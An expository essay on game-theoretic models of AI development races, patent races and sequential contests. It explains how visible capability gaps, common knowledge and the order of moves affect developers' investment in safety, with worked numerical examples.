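# Common knowledge of capabilities in sequential AI races and its effect on investment in safety

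## What a rival can see, and what is settled before effort is spent

An AI race is a competition among developers, whether companies or states, to be first with a powerful AI system. The winner gains a great deal, but haste can cause an accident that harms everyone, including the winner. Precautions take time, money and staff, so a developer that fears losing has a reason to skimp on them. The strength of that reason depends partly on what the developers know about each other. A company that thinks its rival is three years behind has time for a long round of testing, but it may skip the testing if it thinks the rival is only a month behind. The rival's own estimate of the gap matters too, because the rival is making the same calculation.

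Economists began to model races for inventions and patents in the late 1970s. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) applied this work to AI and found, to their surprise, that the more teams know about one another's capabilities, the greater the danger. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck in research and found that openness about capabilities often lowers the risk. The papers disagree because they make different assumptions. Two assumptions that matter throughout the literature are whether rivals can observe capabilities and whether a developer's capability is already fixed when it decides how hard to compete.

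### A race in numbers

Suppose that developer A has a capability of 0.8 and developer B a capability of 0.6. Capability is what a developer could achieve before it gives anything up for safety. Each developer then picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions at all) and 1 (every precaution). Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability, and the remainder is the developer's performance, which decides the race. If A picks a safety of 0.5, its performance is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If B picks 0.5 as well, its performance is 0.1 and A wins. But B can cut its safety to 0.25, which lifts its performance to 0.35 and puts it in front. This is the safety-performance trade-off: the assumption that more safety means a slower or weaker showing in the race. A is the leader and B the laggard, and the 0.2 between their capabilities is the capability gap, Δ. (In models where the race unfolds over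 time, "leader" and "laggard" can refer to progress instead.)

Winning the race with a safety level of 0.25 isn't always B's best choice, because safety in the model is also the probability that the winner's system works. If B wins at 0.25, there is a three-in-four chance of disaster. A developer values its own working system at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's working system at 1 − e. Here e is enmity (η in some papers), which measures how much a developer loses when a rival wins safely, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as much as in a disaster). If e = 1, B prefers its own 25% chance of success to watching A succeed. If e = 0, B should let A win, since A's 50% chance of a working system is worth twice as much to B as its own 25%.

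Each developer's capability is a random draw between 0 and µ, the capability spread. If µ is 10, two developers will usually be several points apart, and since dropping every precaution gains only one point, cutting safety rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.5, the outcome depends almost entirely on who takes the most risk.

The modellers predict the two developers' choices by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone. The example above is not an equilibrium. With enmity at 1, A will answer B's cut in safety with a cut of its own, B will cut again, and so on. Armstrong and colleagues describe such a ratchet as one way real teams could reach the equilibrium. Here the cuts stop when A's safety has fallen to 0.2. A's performance is then 0.6, which B could match only with no safety, making disaster certain. So A wins, as it would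 have if both had stayed at 0.5, but the chance of disaster has risen from 50% to 80%.

All this supposes that the better performer wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model a developer with performance k₁ beats one with performance k₂ with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how surely the better performer wins. Take A at 0.3 and B at 0.1 again. With m = 0 the race is a coin toss whatever anyone does. With m = 1, A wins 55% of the time, with m = 10 about 88%, and as m grows further luck disappears. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a low m where researchers must search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and a high m where the new technology is a further version of an old one. The lower m is, the less a developer buys with each precaution that it drops.

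The same division appears in contest theory, the branch of economics that studies competitions in which players spend effort they can't recover on a prize that only some of them win. Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, sets out the two standard rules. Under the lottery rule, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so efforts of 3 and 1 give chances of 75% and 25%. In an all-pay contest, the player with the highest effort wins for certain. Giving up safety in the AI models corresponds to effort in a contest, but the match is imperfect. A loser in an all-pay contest has still used up its effort, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues only the winner's safety counts, so a laggard that gives up its precautions and still loses is no worse off for having done so.

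### Four things to observe

"Knowing where the rival stands" can mean at least four things. A developer might know the rival's capability, its progress so far (how many of the steps towards the goal it has completed), its current effort (the money, researchers and computing power it is putting in), or the level of safety it has chosen.

B cannot work out A's capability or safety from A's performance alone. If B sees a performance of 0.3, A could have a capability of 0.8 and a safety of 0.5, or a capability of 0.4 and a safety of 0.1, which would make it much weaker and much more reckless. A developer generally needs two of the three numbers to work out the third. The exception is a developer that knows every capability and trusts the others to play the equilibrium, since it can then work out their safety levels without seeing them. This is why Armstrong and colleagues can treat information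 as a matter of capabilities alone.

Other race models differ in what firms can observe about their rivals. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reviews the older ones. In the earliest, each firm makes a single investment choice, so there is nothing to watch. In later ones, firms respond to each other's progress, or progress is private. In the paper's own model, firms watch for one event, a rival's decision to stop advancing its technology. The model also includes a monitoring lag, the time between a rival's act and the moment others learn of it. The lag matters a great deal for any agreement on pacing (holding capability growth to the speed of safety progress), because a developer that keeps to the agreement is exposed for as long as a rival's breach stays hidden.

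### Why common knowledge is more than knowing

The AI race models compare three conditions. With no information, no developer knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew their resources well enough but not how hard AI was or which approach would lead to it. With private information, each developer knows only its own capability. With public information, all capabilities are common knowledge.

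Common knowledge requires more than everyone knowing a fact. Everyone must also know that the others know it, know that the others know that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late but think that nobody else knows. Once one of them mentions it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, although no student has learned anything new about the instructor.

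The extra layers make a practical difference, as an old puzzle shows. Two diners at a barbecue both have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, and says that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring neither moves. Each then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other diner would have seen no sauce and would have reached for a napkin at the first ring. So at the second ring both wipe. Each already knew that somebody was messy. From the announcement, each learned that the other knew it too, and the reasoning can't start without that knowledge.

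Now put A and B in the same position. Each has learned both capabilities through a leak, and A does not know that B has seen A's figure. A has to consider that B may underrate it, think the race close, and cut safety to win it. A may then trim its own safety as a precaution, against a threat that does not exist. If an outside body published both figures, neither developer would learn a new number, but A would lose that particular reason for cutting corners. (It might have others.)

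Emery-Xu and colleagues say common knowledge of capabilities is unlikely in real races, and point to the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and the Soviet bioweapons programme. They also quote Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing to support work on the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

### Where capability comes from

The other assumption concerns when capability is settled. In some models, each side starts with a fixed capability and decides only how much to spend, or how much safety to give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat a state's capability as the result of things like its GDP and military budget, which it can't change during the race. Both they and Armstrong's group draw capabilities at random, but only once, before a single-round race, so the developers take them as given.

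The draw of abilities matters more when it is repeated. *Multi-Stage Contests with Stochastic Ability* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) studies contests in which each player's ability is drawn at random before every round, and both players see the result before choosing their efforts. The paper's motivation is that athletes, managers and researchers have good and bad days, and their opponents can often tell. A player who is weaker on average may be stronger on a given day, and so has a reason to compete.

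Finally, effort may build capability, so that what a developer can do next year depends on its effort this year. Developers then create the capability gap between them and can close it.

| Capability is | Each side knows only its own | Both capabilities are common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| fixed before effort | Two strangers play chess online without ratings | Two club players with published ratings play chess |
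| drawn by chance and revealed before effort | Poker players look at their own cards | Tennis players warm up in front of each other, and one has a stiff shoulder |
| built up by effort | Students revise at home for the same scholarship | Weightlifters train in one gym for the same meet |

The two AI race models described so far are in the top row, and Konrad and Kovenock's contests are in the middle row on the right. The bottom row is most like actual AI development, where capability comes from spending on researchers and chips. Models in that row are also the hardest to solve, which is presumably one reason the early AI race models don't fall there.

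### Turns and stages

Economists use the word "sequential" for two different kinds of contest. In a contest in turns, players move one after another, and later movers see what earlier ones have spent, as when a company sets its budget after reading a rival's published accounts. In a contest in stages, there are several rounds, and everyone sees the outcome of one before the next begins, though players may well move simultaneously within a round. Konrad's example is tennis, where points make up games, games make up sets and sets make up the match. An AI race can be sequential in both ways at once, with developers responding to each other's moves within one generation of systems and carrying a lead or a deficit into the next.

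Players in either kind of contest have to think ahead, and game theorists model this with backward induction. They start from the last move, work out what a rational player would do there, and then step back one move at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times, and who each need the other's help to bring in the whole harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later reasons that once her neighbour's crop is in, he will have nothing more to gain from her and won't return the favour. So she doesn't help him, he doesn't help her, and part of both crops rots. Her reasoning works only if she knows that he is rational and what he stands to gain. The more moves a game has, the more layers of such knowledge the players need, so a long race among AI developers requires many. Fudenberg and Koh call a firm's belief that its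 rival is rational "trust", and treat it separately from what the firm can see.

### Giving up or gambling

A player who thinks ahead may put in less effort for two reasons. The first is the discouragement effect, in which a player tries less hard because it sees that it is behind or weaker. A tennis player who has lost the first two sets must win three in a row, and winning the third only means having to fight just as hard for the fourth. The second is hold-up, in which a player does not invest because later competition would take away the return. This can happen even when players are exactly level. Konrad and Kovenock find it in any tournament where the late rounds take so much effort that reaching them is worth little, so nobody tries very hard in the early ones. Hold-up can also reduce investment in safety. A developer that could work for a year on finding cheaper precautions may decide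 not to if it expects its rivals to force it to turn every saving into speed.

Discouragement is a problem in a sales competition, which is meant to get people to work, but in an AI race it could make the race safer. If B's capability is 0.1 instead of 0.6 and enmity stays at 1, B's performance is only 0.1 even with no precautions, so A can hold its safety at 0.7 and still not lose. A laggard that gives up stops cutting safety and also takes pressure off the leader. But a laggard may look at the same gap, decide that a gamble is its only chance, and cut safety more than it would have in a level race.

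Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that whether a visible gap makes the race safer or more dangerous depends on the size of the gap and the enmity between rivals. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, avoids risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is closer to the leader cuts corners and gambles. There is a little laboratory evidence that laggards gamble. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race each other and found that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, though this came from an exploratory analysis.

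## Patent races, 1983 to 2007: a visible lead and the firm behind

A patent goes to whoever makes the discovery first, however narrow the margin. The first economic models of this competition left out most of what happens during a race. In Loury's (1979) model, each firm decides once, at the start, how much to spend on research. Its spending sets its hazard rate, x, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery, given that it hasn't yet done so. The firm therefore succeeds by time t with probability 1 − exp(−xt). The first firm to succeed gets the whole prize. Lee and Wilde (1980) kept this set-up but let each firm pay for its research as it goes, until one of them succeeds.

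*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) works through Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's. In both, a firm's chance of being first equals its hazard rate divided by the sum of all firms' hazard rates, as under the lottery rule in contest theory. With more rivals, each firm does less research in Loury's model but researches faster in Lee and Wilde's.

A firm cannot get ahead in either model. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.1 a year has a 9.5% chance of making the discovery in the coming year, whether it started yesterday or ten years ago. Its past research does not affect its prospects, so a rival that could see into its laboratory would learn nothing useful. Vickers concludes that these are not properly models of races.

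### A head start of one day

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) treat research as cumulative. In their first model, a firm's hazard rate rises with its experience, the time it has spent on research. All firms work at the same pace and cost, so a late starter can never catch up in experience, although it may still get lucky and make the discovery first. A firm that stops cannot re-enter. The model assumes that one firm researching alone expects a profit, while two firms that both continue until the discovery expect losses.

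If firm 1 starts a day before firm 2 and both know it, firm 2 should quit immediately. Any other lead, however small, would have the same effect. The paper calls this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

The argument works backwards from a late stage of the race. Research loses money at first, because an inexperienced firm pays the full cost for a small chance of success. As each firm gains experience, it approaches a point at which it would carry on even against an active rival. Firm 1 reaches that point a day earlier and will never quit afterwards, so firm 2, which still expects to lose money against a permanent rival, has to quit. Just before that point, firm 1 can see that it is about to have the race to itself, so it won't quit then either, and firm 2 knows this. The same reasoning applies at each earlier moment, back to the start. If firm 2 entered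 the race, it would therefore expect to lose money, even counting its chance of a lucky discovery.

This result is surprising because firm 2 would be almost as likely as firm 1 to win if both stayed in. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that a good chance of winning is not enough to keep a laggard in the race unless it also has some hope of becoming the favourite.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that there is room for only one firm. If two could both expect a profit, both would stay. The result also fails if firms can make binding commitments, because a laggard that committed to continue whatever happened would drive the leader out. Firm 1's confidence also depends on common knowledge of the head start. If firm 1 didn't know it was ahead, it couldn't count on firm 2 to leave first, and firm 2 would have some reason to stay.

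### Two ways back into the race

A firm that is behind may have a better chance if research comes in stages. In the second model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patentable design. Either firm may make that first breakthrough, and everyone learns of it immediately. A less experienced firm can therefore leapfrog the leader, which may then be the one to quit.

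The value of the first breakthrough depends on whether the other firm follows. Suppose the patent is worth 100, second-stage research costs 10 a year, each firm's hazard rate in that stage is 0.2 and the discount rate is 5%. A firm alone in the second stage expects (0.2 × 100 − 10) / (0.05 + 0.2) = 40. If both firms reach that stage, the denominator also includes the rival's hazard rate, and each expects about 22. An early breakthrough can make the rival quit, but later on the rival may have enough first-stage experience to stay in anyway. Depending on the costs and the chances of success, a firm that is behind in the first stage may quit at the start, try for a limited time, or stay until its rival makes the breakthrough.

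The other way for the firm behind to get back into the race is a monitoring lag. In the third model, a firm can advance by one or two steps in each period, or do nothing, and it learns only afterwards what its rival did. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one, so a firm without competition would take one at a time. Progress doesn't depend on luck, and the first firm to complete a fixed number of steps wins the patent. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles an exact tie.

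Suppose the leader needs one more step to win and the laggard needs two. The prize is 10, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 2.5. If the leader were sure that the laggard would quit, it would take a single step. But then the laggard could take a double step, tie, and have an even chance of the prize. If the leader always took a double step to prevent this, the laggard would quit, and the leader would have wasted money on the double step. In equilibrium, both firms therefore randomize. The leader takes a single step half the time and a double step the other half, while the laggard quits 70% of the time and takes a double step otherwise. The laggard's average profit is zero, and it wins 7.5% of the time.

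If the gap is two steps or more, the laggard quits and the leader proceeds at the lower-cost pace. A bigger prize doesn't bring the laggard back, although it does make firms compete harder when they are level or one step apart. Better monitoring reduces competition in this model. When Fudenberg and colleagues halve the monitoring lag, so that firms can respond after half a step, the laggard competes only if it is within half a step of the leader. As the lag approaches zero, so does the gap at which the laggard gives up, and the one-day result returns.

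### Working back from the finishing line

These examples treat the two firms as equally keen and able. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, let the firms differ in how much they value the prize, how heavily they discount the future and how efficiently they do research, as well as in how far they have to go. The firms take turns, and on each turn a firm can advance as far as it is willing to pay for.

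Vickers explains the solution with a map of all the positions the two firms could be in. Each firm has a maximum distance from the finish that it could cover in one move without spending more than the prize is worth to it. If both firms are within their maximum distances, whichever moves next wins at once. If only firm A is within its distance, B should give up, because any advance short of the finish would let A win on its next turn. A then doesn't need to hurry, because B has no reason to spend anything. These positions form A's "safety zone". Vickers next finds the positions from which a firm can reach its safety zone in one move and still make a profit, and repeats this step outwards until the map is full.

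From nearly every starting position, the winner is determined before the race begins. Harris and Vickers found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition can affect its behaviour only in the first stage. But a firm that is further from the finish may still be in its safety zone if it wants the prize much more than its rival does, or is more patient. To know whether its rival will quit, a firm therefore has to know both the rival's progress and how much the rival wants to win.

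Vickers also considers an established monopolist that doesn't care about winning the patent but wants to stop a newcomer from getting it. This resembles enmity in the AI models, where a developer loses something when its rival succeeds. The monopolist has an advantage because it doesn't have to finish. The newcomer has to subtract the cost of finishing from the value of the prize when it decides what a good position is worth, but the monopolist would pay up to the full amount it stands to lose to block the newcomer at any point. If the newcomer knows this, it may never start, and then neither firm spends anything.

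### A race of five steps

A small example shows how a laggard can waste its money. Two firms take turns competing for a prize of 3.5. On its turn, a firm either pays 1 to advance one step or quits for good. The leader moves first and needs two steps to win, while the laggard needs three. Both firms can see everything.

With one step to go, the leader will pay 1 to collect 3.5, whatever the laggard has done. So after the leader's first step, the laggard has one turn left, and one step can't get it to the finish. It would lose 1 by paying for that step, so it quits, and the leader makes a profit of 1.5. The laggard's project would have been worth doing without a rival, since it could have paid 3 for a prize of 3.5. But if it had spent the money anyway, the invention would not have arrived any sooner, because the leader takes the same two steps either way.

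If the leader's position is hidden, the laggard can't tell how far its rival has to go or whether the rival is still in the race. The laggard believes that the rival needs four steps with probability p and two steps with probability 1 − p. We assume that the rival behaves as it would if its position were visible. With two steps to go, it advances at every turn. With four to go, it quits, because it would have to pay 4 for a prize of 3.5.

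If the laggard keeps advancing, it makes 0.5 when the rival needs four steps and loses 1 when the rival needs two. If p is the probability that the rival needs four steps, the laggard's expected profit is 0.5p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above two thirds. If it has to pay for all three steps in advance, 3.5p must exceed 3, so p must be above six sevenths, or about 86%. So when the profit margin is thin, hiding the leader's position keeps the laggard in the race only if the laggard is fairly sure that the rival is far from finishing. If the prize were 10, p would only have to be above one in eight for a laggard paying step by step.

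A real rival might behave differently when its progress is secret. With a prize of 10, a rival needing four steps might stay in, hoping that the laggard would mistake it for one needing two and quit. A full solution has to work out beliefs and behaviour together. Vickers thought that game theorists did not yet know enough about incomplete information to do this for his own race model. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, later modelled rivals whose private information changes during the race.

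### When progress is uncertain

The laggard in the five-step race quits because it knows that the leader will finish in two turns. Research is seldom so predictable, and Vickers also studied a race in which effort makes completing a step more likely but not certain. A firm's effort, x, is its hazard rate for completing the next step, and it costs ½x² per unit of time. The first firm to complete all its steps wins, and each can always see how many steps the other has left. The efforts below are fractions of the prize.

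| Steps left for leader and laggard | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (level) | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 |
| 2 and 2 (level) | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 |
| 1 and 1 (level) | 0.667 | 0.667 |

When the leader needs two steps and the laggard needs three, as in the example above, the laggard now stays in the race. It puts in about 60% as much effort as the leader and wins about 23% of the time. Seeing the gap still lowers its effort. If it wrongly thought the leader also needed three steps, its effort would be more than 50% higher, at 0.299 instead of 0.190.

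A one-step lead discourages the laggard but barely reduces the leader's effort, while a two-step lead makes both firms ease off. When the leader has one step left and the laggard has three, the leader puts in less than half the effort it would if each had two left, even though the total distance remaining is the same. The firms' combined effort is only a third of what it would be if they were level.

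Vickers found a neater version of the same pattern in a tug-of-war, where the first firm to get a given number of steps ahead wins. The leader tries twice as hard as the laggard when it is one step ahead, four times as hard when it is two ahead, and eight times as hard when it is three ahead. This happens even though the leader's own effort also falls as the gap widens. The leader's chance of completing the next step first therefore rises from two thirds to four fifths and then to eight ninths. The exact numbers depend on the cost function he chose, and he presents the race in the table as an illustration rather than a general result.

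Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, reached similar conclusions. In their main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort increases as the gap narrows. In these races luck can bring the laggard level again, and a firm can cut its effort without quitting, so the abrupt exit of the 1983 models becomes a gradual loss of effort. (Economists later found similar discouragement in contests with several stages.)

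### Long shots

So far the laggard has chosen only how hard to try, but it may also be able to choose a riskier project. Luís Cabral, in 2003, and Axel Anderson and Cabral, in 2007, modelled rivals that make this choice. The five-step race shows why falling behind can make a bad bet attractive.

In the earlier version, where everyone can see everything, the laggard has one turn left after the leader's first step. An ordinary step can't win the race. If the laggard can instead pay 1 to try a long shot, which completes the whole project with probability s and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected profit is 3.5s − 1. This is positive if s is above two sevenths, or about 29%.

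When s = 0.3, the long shot moves the laggard forward by 0.9 of a step on average, which is less than the ordinary step it could buy for the same price. A firm with no rival would do better to take three ordinary steps. So would the leader, if it had the same choice. Its ordinary steps bring an average profit of 0.75, allowing for the chance that the laggard gets lucky, while trying the long shot first would bring about 0.42. Only the laggard prefers the long shot, because ordinary steps would not help it.

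Being behind isn't enough to make the laggard gamble. If s is below two sevenths, it quits, as before. The same visible gap can therefore make one laggard quit and another gamble, depending on the odds of the long shot and the size of the prize. The laggard's losses must also be limited for it to gamble, and here it can lose no more than the 1 it pays for the attempt.

In these patent-race models, a firm can lose its research money and the prize, but its failed project doesn't hurt anyone else. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) contrast these models with their own, in which research by either firm can cause a disaster for both.

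Suppose that a failed long shot also causes an accident that costs each firm 1. The laggard's expected profit from the gamble becomes 3.5s − 1 − (1 − s), so it now needs a chance of success above 44% instead of 29%. The prospect of an accident makes the laggard more careful, but it considers only its own loss. If it also counted the leader's loss, it would need a chance of success above 55%.

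## Contests in turns and in stages, 1987 to 2025: discouragement and hold-up

Firms in the patent races quit, eased off or gambled once they fell behind. Contest theorists study the same behaviour without modelling the research itself. In their contests, how much players spend depends on whether they can see how strong their rivals are and how much those rivals have already spent.

### The favourite and the underdog

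Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that when one player can commit to an effort before its rival chooses, a favourite commits more than it would if both chose at the same time, while an underdog commits less. Baik and Shogren (1992), in a comment on Dixit's paper, define the favourite as the player whose chance of winning is above one half when both choose at the same time.

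In a contest under the lottery rule, each player's chance of winning is proportional to their effort. In this example, the prize is worth 1.5 to the favourite and 1 to the underdog, and both know these values. Wolfgang Leininger derived the equilibrium efforts for such contests in 1993. His formulas, which Ludwig (2011) restates in *Contests*, give the following results.

| Who moves first | Favourite's effort | Underdog's effort | Total effort | Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's profit | Underdog's profit |
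|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 60% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Favourite | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Underdog | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The pattern comes from how each player responds to the other. As the favourite's effort rises from zero, the underdog at first spends more in response, but once the favourite has spent more than 0.25, any further increase makes the underdog cut back. When both choose at once, the favourite spends 0.36, which is already past that point, so a favourite that can go first spends even more to push the underdog's effort down. The favourite responds to extra effort by the underdog by spending more itself, until the underdog's spending reaches 0.375, which is more than the underdog would want to spend. An underdog that goes first therefore holds back to avoid provoking the favourite.

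A large enough difference shuts the underdog out altogether. If the prize were worth 2 to the favourite, it would spend 1 and the underdog would spend nothing. (Favourites in the laboratory also overspend when they move first, as Shogren and Baik (1992), in *Favorites and Underdogs*, found.)

In Dixit's paper the order of moves is given. Baik and Shogren, and separately Leininger, let the players choose when to move, which reverses his conclusion. In the table, the underdog does better by moving early whatever the favourite does. Since the underdog will move early, the favourite does better by waiting, which earns it 0.67 rather than the 0.54 it gets if it moves early too. The underdog openly commits to a small effort, the favourite reduces its own effort slightly, and both earn more than if they had moved at once. *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994)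 summarises Leininger's theorems as showing that the weaker player leads and that total spending is lower than when both move at once.

When two players differ in strength, the way visible effort affects total effort depends on which player commits first. The favourable result requires the stronger player to be able to wait. These models attach no penalty to waiting, but in a technology race the stronger player may lose its lead by doing so.

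### Why visible effort adds up

Under the lottery rule, two identical players each spend a quarter of the prize regardless of the order of moves, but the order matters with three or more. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2024) solves such contests for any number of identical players, some or all of whom can see what earlier players have spent.

Suppose three players compete for a prize of 1. If none can see what the others spend, each spends 0.22, for a total of 0.67. If they move one after another and everyone can see each move, player 1 spends 0.36, player 2 spends 0.26 and player 3 spends 0.17, for a total of 0.79. Player 3 is discouraged, meaning that it spends less than it would if no spending were visible, but the other two increase their spending by more than player 3 reduces its own.

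The usual way to solve a game like this is to write down player 3's best reply, feed it into player 2's decision, and feed both into player 1's. The formulas become unmanageable almost immediately. Hinnosaar instead starts from the total at the end, X, and works out what earlier players must have spent for the contest to end there. If player 3 replies optimally, players 1 and 2 must together have spent X². If player 2 also acts optimally, player 1 must have spent X²(2X − 1). Nobody moves before player 1, and that last condition reduces to 6X² − 6X + 1 = 0. The solution is X = 0.79. (The equation has a smaller root too, but it would require a negative effort from player 1.)

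Hinnosaar shows that discouragement is less than one-to-one: when earlier players spend more, later players cut back by less than the increase. At the efforts above, if players 1 and 2 together spent an extra 0.01, player 3 would spend about 0.004 less, so the total would rise. Early movers know that their spending makes later movers spend less, which gives them a reason to spend more than they otherwise would. If later players cut back so much that the total fell, some player could profit by changing plans, and the efforts would not be an equilibrium.

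The effect grows quickly with the number of players. Five players moving in turn produce more total effort than 24 moving at once, and 14 moving in turn produce more than 16,000 moving at once. Players who move earlier also earn more. But in the three-player example, even player 1 earns less than it would if no player could see the others' moves (0.10 instead of 0.11), so all three would be better off without that information.

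Hinnosaar concludes that an organiser who wants effort, as in a research competition, should disclose all earlier efforts, while an organiser who thinks the effort wasteful, as in lobbying, should hide them. In an AI race, a higher total effort might be harmless or even welcome if developers compete by hiring researchers, but if they compete by dropping precautions, the result counts against letting each see how much the others have dropped. It would be rash to rely heavily on this result, because the model assumes identical players who each move only once and see the sum of earlier efforts with certainty. Hinnosaar notes that early movers may lose some of their power to commit if disclosure is only probable.

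Players in his model can see effort, whereas Ludwig studies what happens when they can see a rival's strength, which in her model is how much the rival values the prize (or, equivalently, how easily it can produce effort). Making strengths public leaves expected total effort unchanged if both players move at once, but lowers it if they move in turn. An organiser who wants more effort would therefore reveal effort and conceal strengths, while the players would prefer strengths to be public.

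### Good days and bad days

In all of these contests, a player's strength stays the same throughout. In *Contests with stochastic abilities* (2010), Konrad and Kovenock instead publicly redraw both players' abilities before every round and use the all-pay rule. Ability corresponds to capability in an AI race. An earlier version of the paper dates from 2006.

Suppose the prize is 1 and an effort of x costs x divided by the player's ability. If both players have an ability of 1 and one chooses a predictable effort, the other can spend slightly more and win. So each picks an effort at random between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. An effort of 0.3 then wins 30% of the time and costs 0.3, so its expected profit is 0, and the same is true of every other effort in that range. On average each player spends half the prize, so together they spend all of it.

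If one player instead has an ability of 2, it still chooses at random between 0 and 1, but its rival stays out half the time and otherwise chooses from the same range. The abler player wins 75% of the time and has an expected profit of 0.5. In general, its expected profit is 1 minus the ratio of the weaker ability to the stronger. The weaker player's expected profit is still 0, however small the difference in ability.

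A player who is always a little weaker would therefore have no reason to enter. But if chance sets each player's ability at 1 or 2, with equal probability, just before the contest, each has a one-in-four chance of being the abler player, with an expected profit of 0.5. Its expected profit before abilities are drawn is therefore 1/8. Konrad and Kovenock compare taking part to holding an option, because a player makes a profit on average when it is abler and loses nothing on average otherwise.

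For the same reason, players benefit when their ability varies. If a player and a rival both always have a cost of 1 per unit of effort, each has an expected profit of 0. If the player's cost is instead 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, its average cost is unchanged, but its expected profit rises to 0.25. The rival's rises to about 0.17, because the two are no longer evenly matched and compete less fiercely. Konrad and Kovenock prove that greater variation in a player's ability never helps the rival more than it helps the player. It can also hurt a rival that starts with a clear advantage. If the rival's cost is 0.6 and the player's is 1, the same variation in the player's cost reduces the rival's expected profit from 0.4 to 0.3.

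Konrad and Kovenock compare abilities that vary with abilities that don't, and in both cases the players know each other's abilities before they compete. They don't consider hidden abilities, but the example with abilities of 1 or 2 is simple enough to solve for that case too. If each player knows only its own ability, each still expects a profit of 1/8, and together they still spend three quarters of the prize. But an able player makes more effort because it can't tell when its rival is weak, and a weak player makes less because its rival may be able. Total effort averages 1.25 units with private abilities and 1.125 when abilities are common knowledge, so in this example common knowledge lowers total effort by a tenth without changing expected profit.

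### One battle down

The difference between 0 and 1/8 determines whether a laggard keeps trying in a longer contest. One example is a best-of-three match in which each battle is an all-pay contest and the first player to win two battles receives a prize of 1.

When abilities are equal and fixed, a score of one all leads to a deciding battle from which each player expects a payoff of 0, because the effort of fighting it uses up the whole prize. A player who is one down therefore gains nothing by levelling the score and gives up after losing the first battle. The leader then wins the second without effort. All the fighting takes place in the first battle, where the players' combined effort averages 1.

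Now let chance set both abilities afresh at 1 or 2 before every battle. At one all, each player expects 1/8. The laggard has 1/8 to gain by winning the second battle, and the leader has 7/8 to lose (the difference between winning the match on the spot and going to a decider). The match is still very uneven, but the laggard no longer gives up. Its chance of winning the second battle depends on the abilities that come up:

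| Abilities in the second battle | How often this happens | Laggard's chance of winning the battle |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 7.1% |
| Laggard 2, leader 1 | 25% | 14.3% |
| Laggard 1, leader 2 | 25% | 3.6% |

On average, the laggard wins the second battle about 8% of the time and the match about 4% of the time, since it must also win the deciding battle. Before the first battle, each player expects a payoff of about 0.11 from the match, compared with 0 when abilities are fixed.

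Konrad and Kovenock say that chance "partially" resolves the problem, and the laggard's 8% chance of winning the second battle shows that the effect can be small. The effect grows with the variation in ability. If the possible abilities were 1 and 10, the laggard would win the second battle about 28% of the time. For AI developers, the effect depends on how much their relative capabilities shift between one generation of systems and the next. A company that is behind this year has more reason to keep going if next year's method might suit it better, and less if it is behind because of something durable, such as a smaller supply of chips.

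Smaller prizes along the way can make a player who is further behind more likely to win the next battle. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, keep abilities fixed and known but give the winner of each battle a separate prize. A company that sells every generation of its systems competes for such prizes. If the final prize is 1, each battle is worth 0.1 and the players are equally able, a player who is one battle behind wins the next battle only 4.5% of the time, while a player who is two or more behind wins it half the time.

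The reason is that a leader one battle ahead would lose the whole value of its lead if the score became level, so it fights hard. A leader two battles ahead would still be in front after a defeat. Neither player then cares about the next battle except for the 0.1 prize, and they compete for that as equals. The laggard may therefore win a few battles in a row and get back into contention. With equal abilities and no intermediate prizes, it would have given up as soon as it fell behind.

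### A final worth nothing

Hold-up, unlike discouragement, can occur when nobody is behind. For example, four equally able players might compete in a knockout tournament with a prize of 1 for the champion, with their abilities fixed and known to everyone. The two finalists would together put in effort worth the entire prize, so a place in the final is worth 0 and nobody makes any effort in the semi-finals. Konrad and Kovenock point out that this is a puzzle for all-pay models of tournaments, because real players put a great deal of effort into the early rounds.

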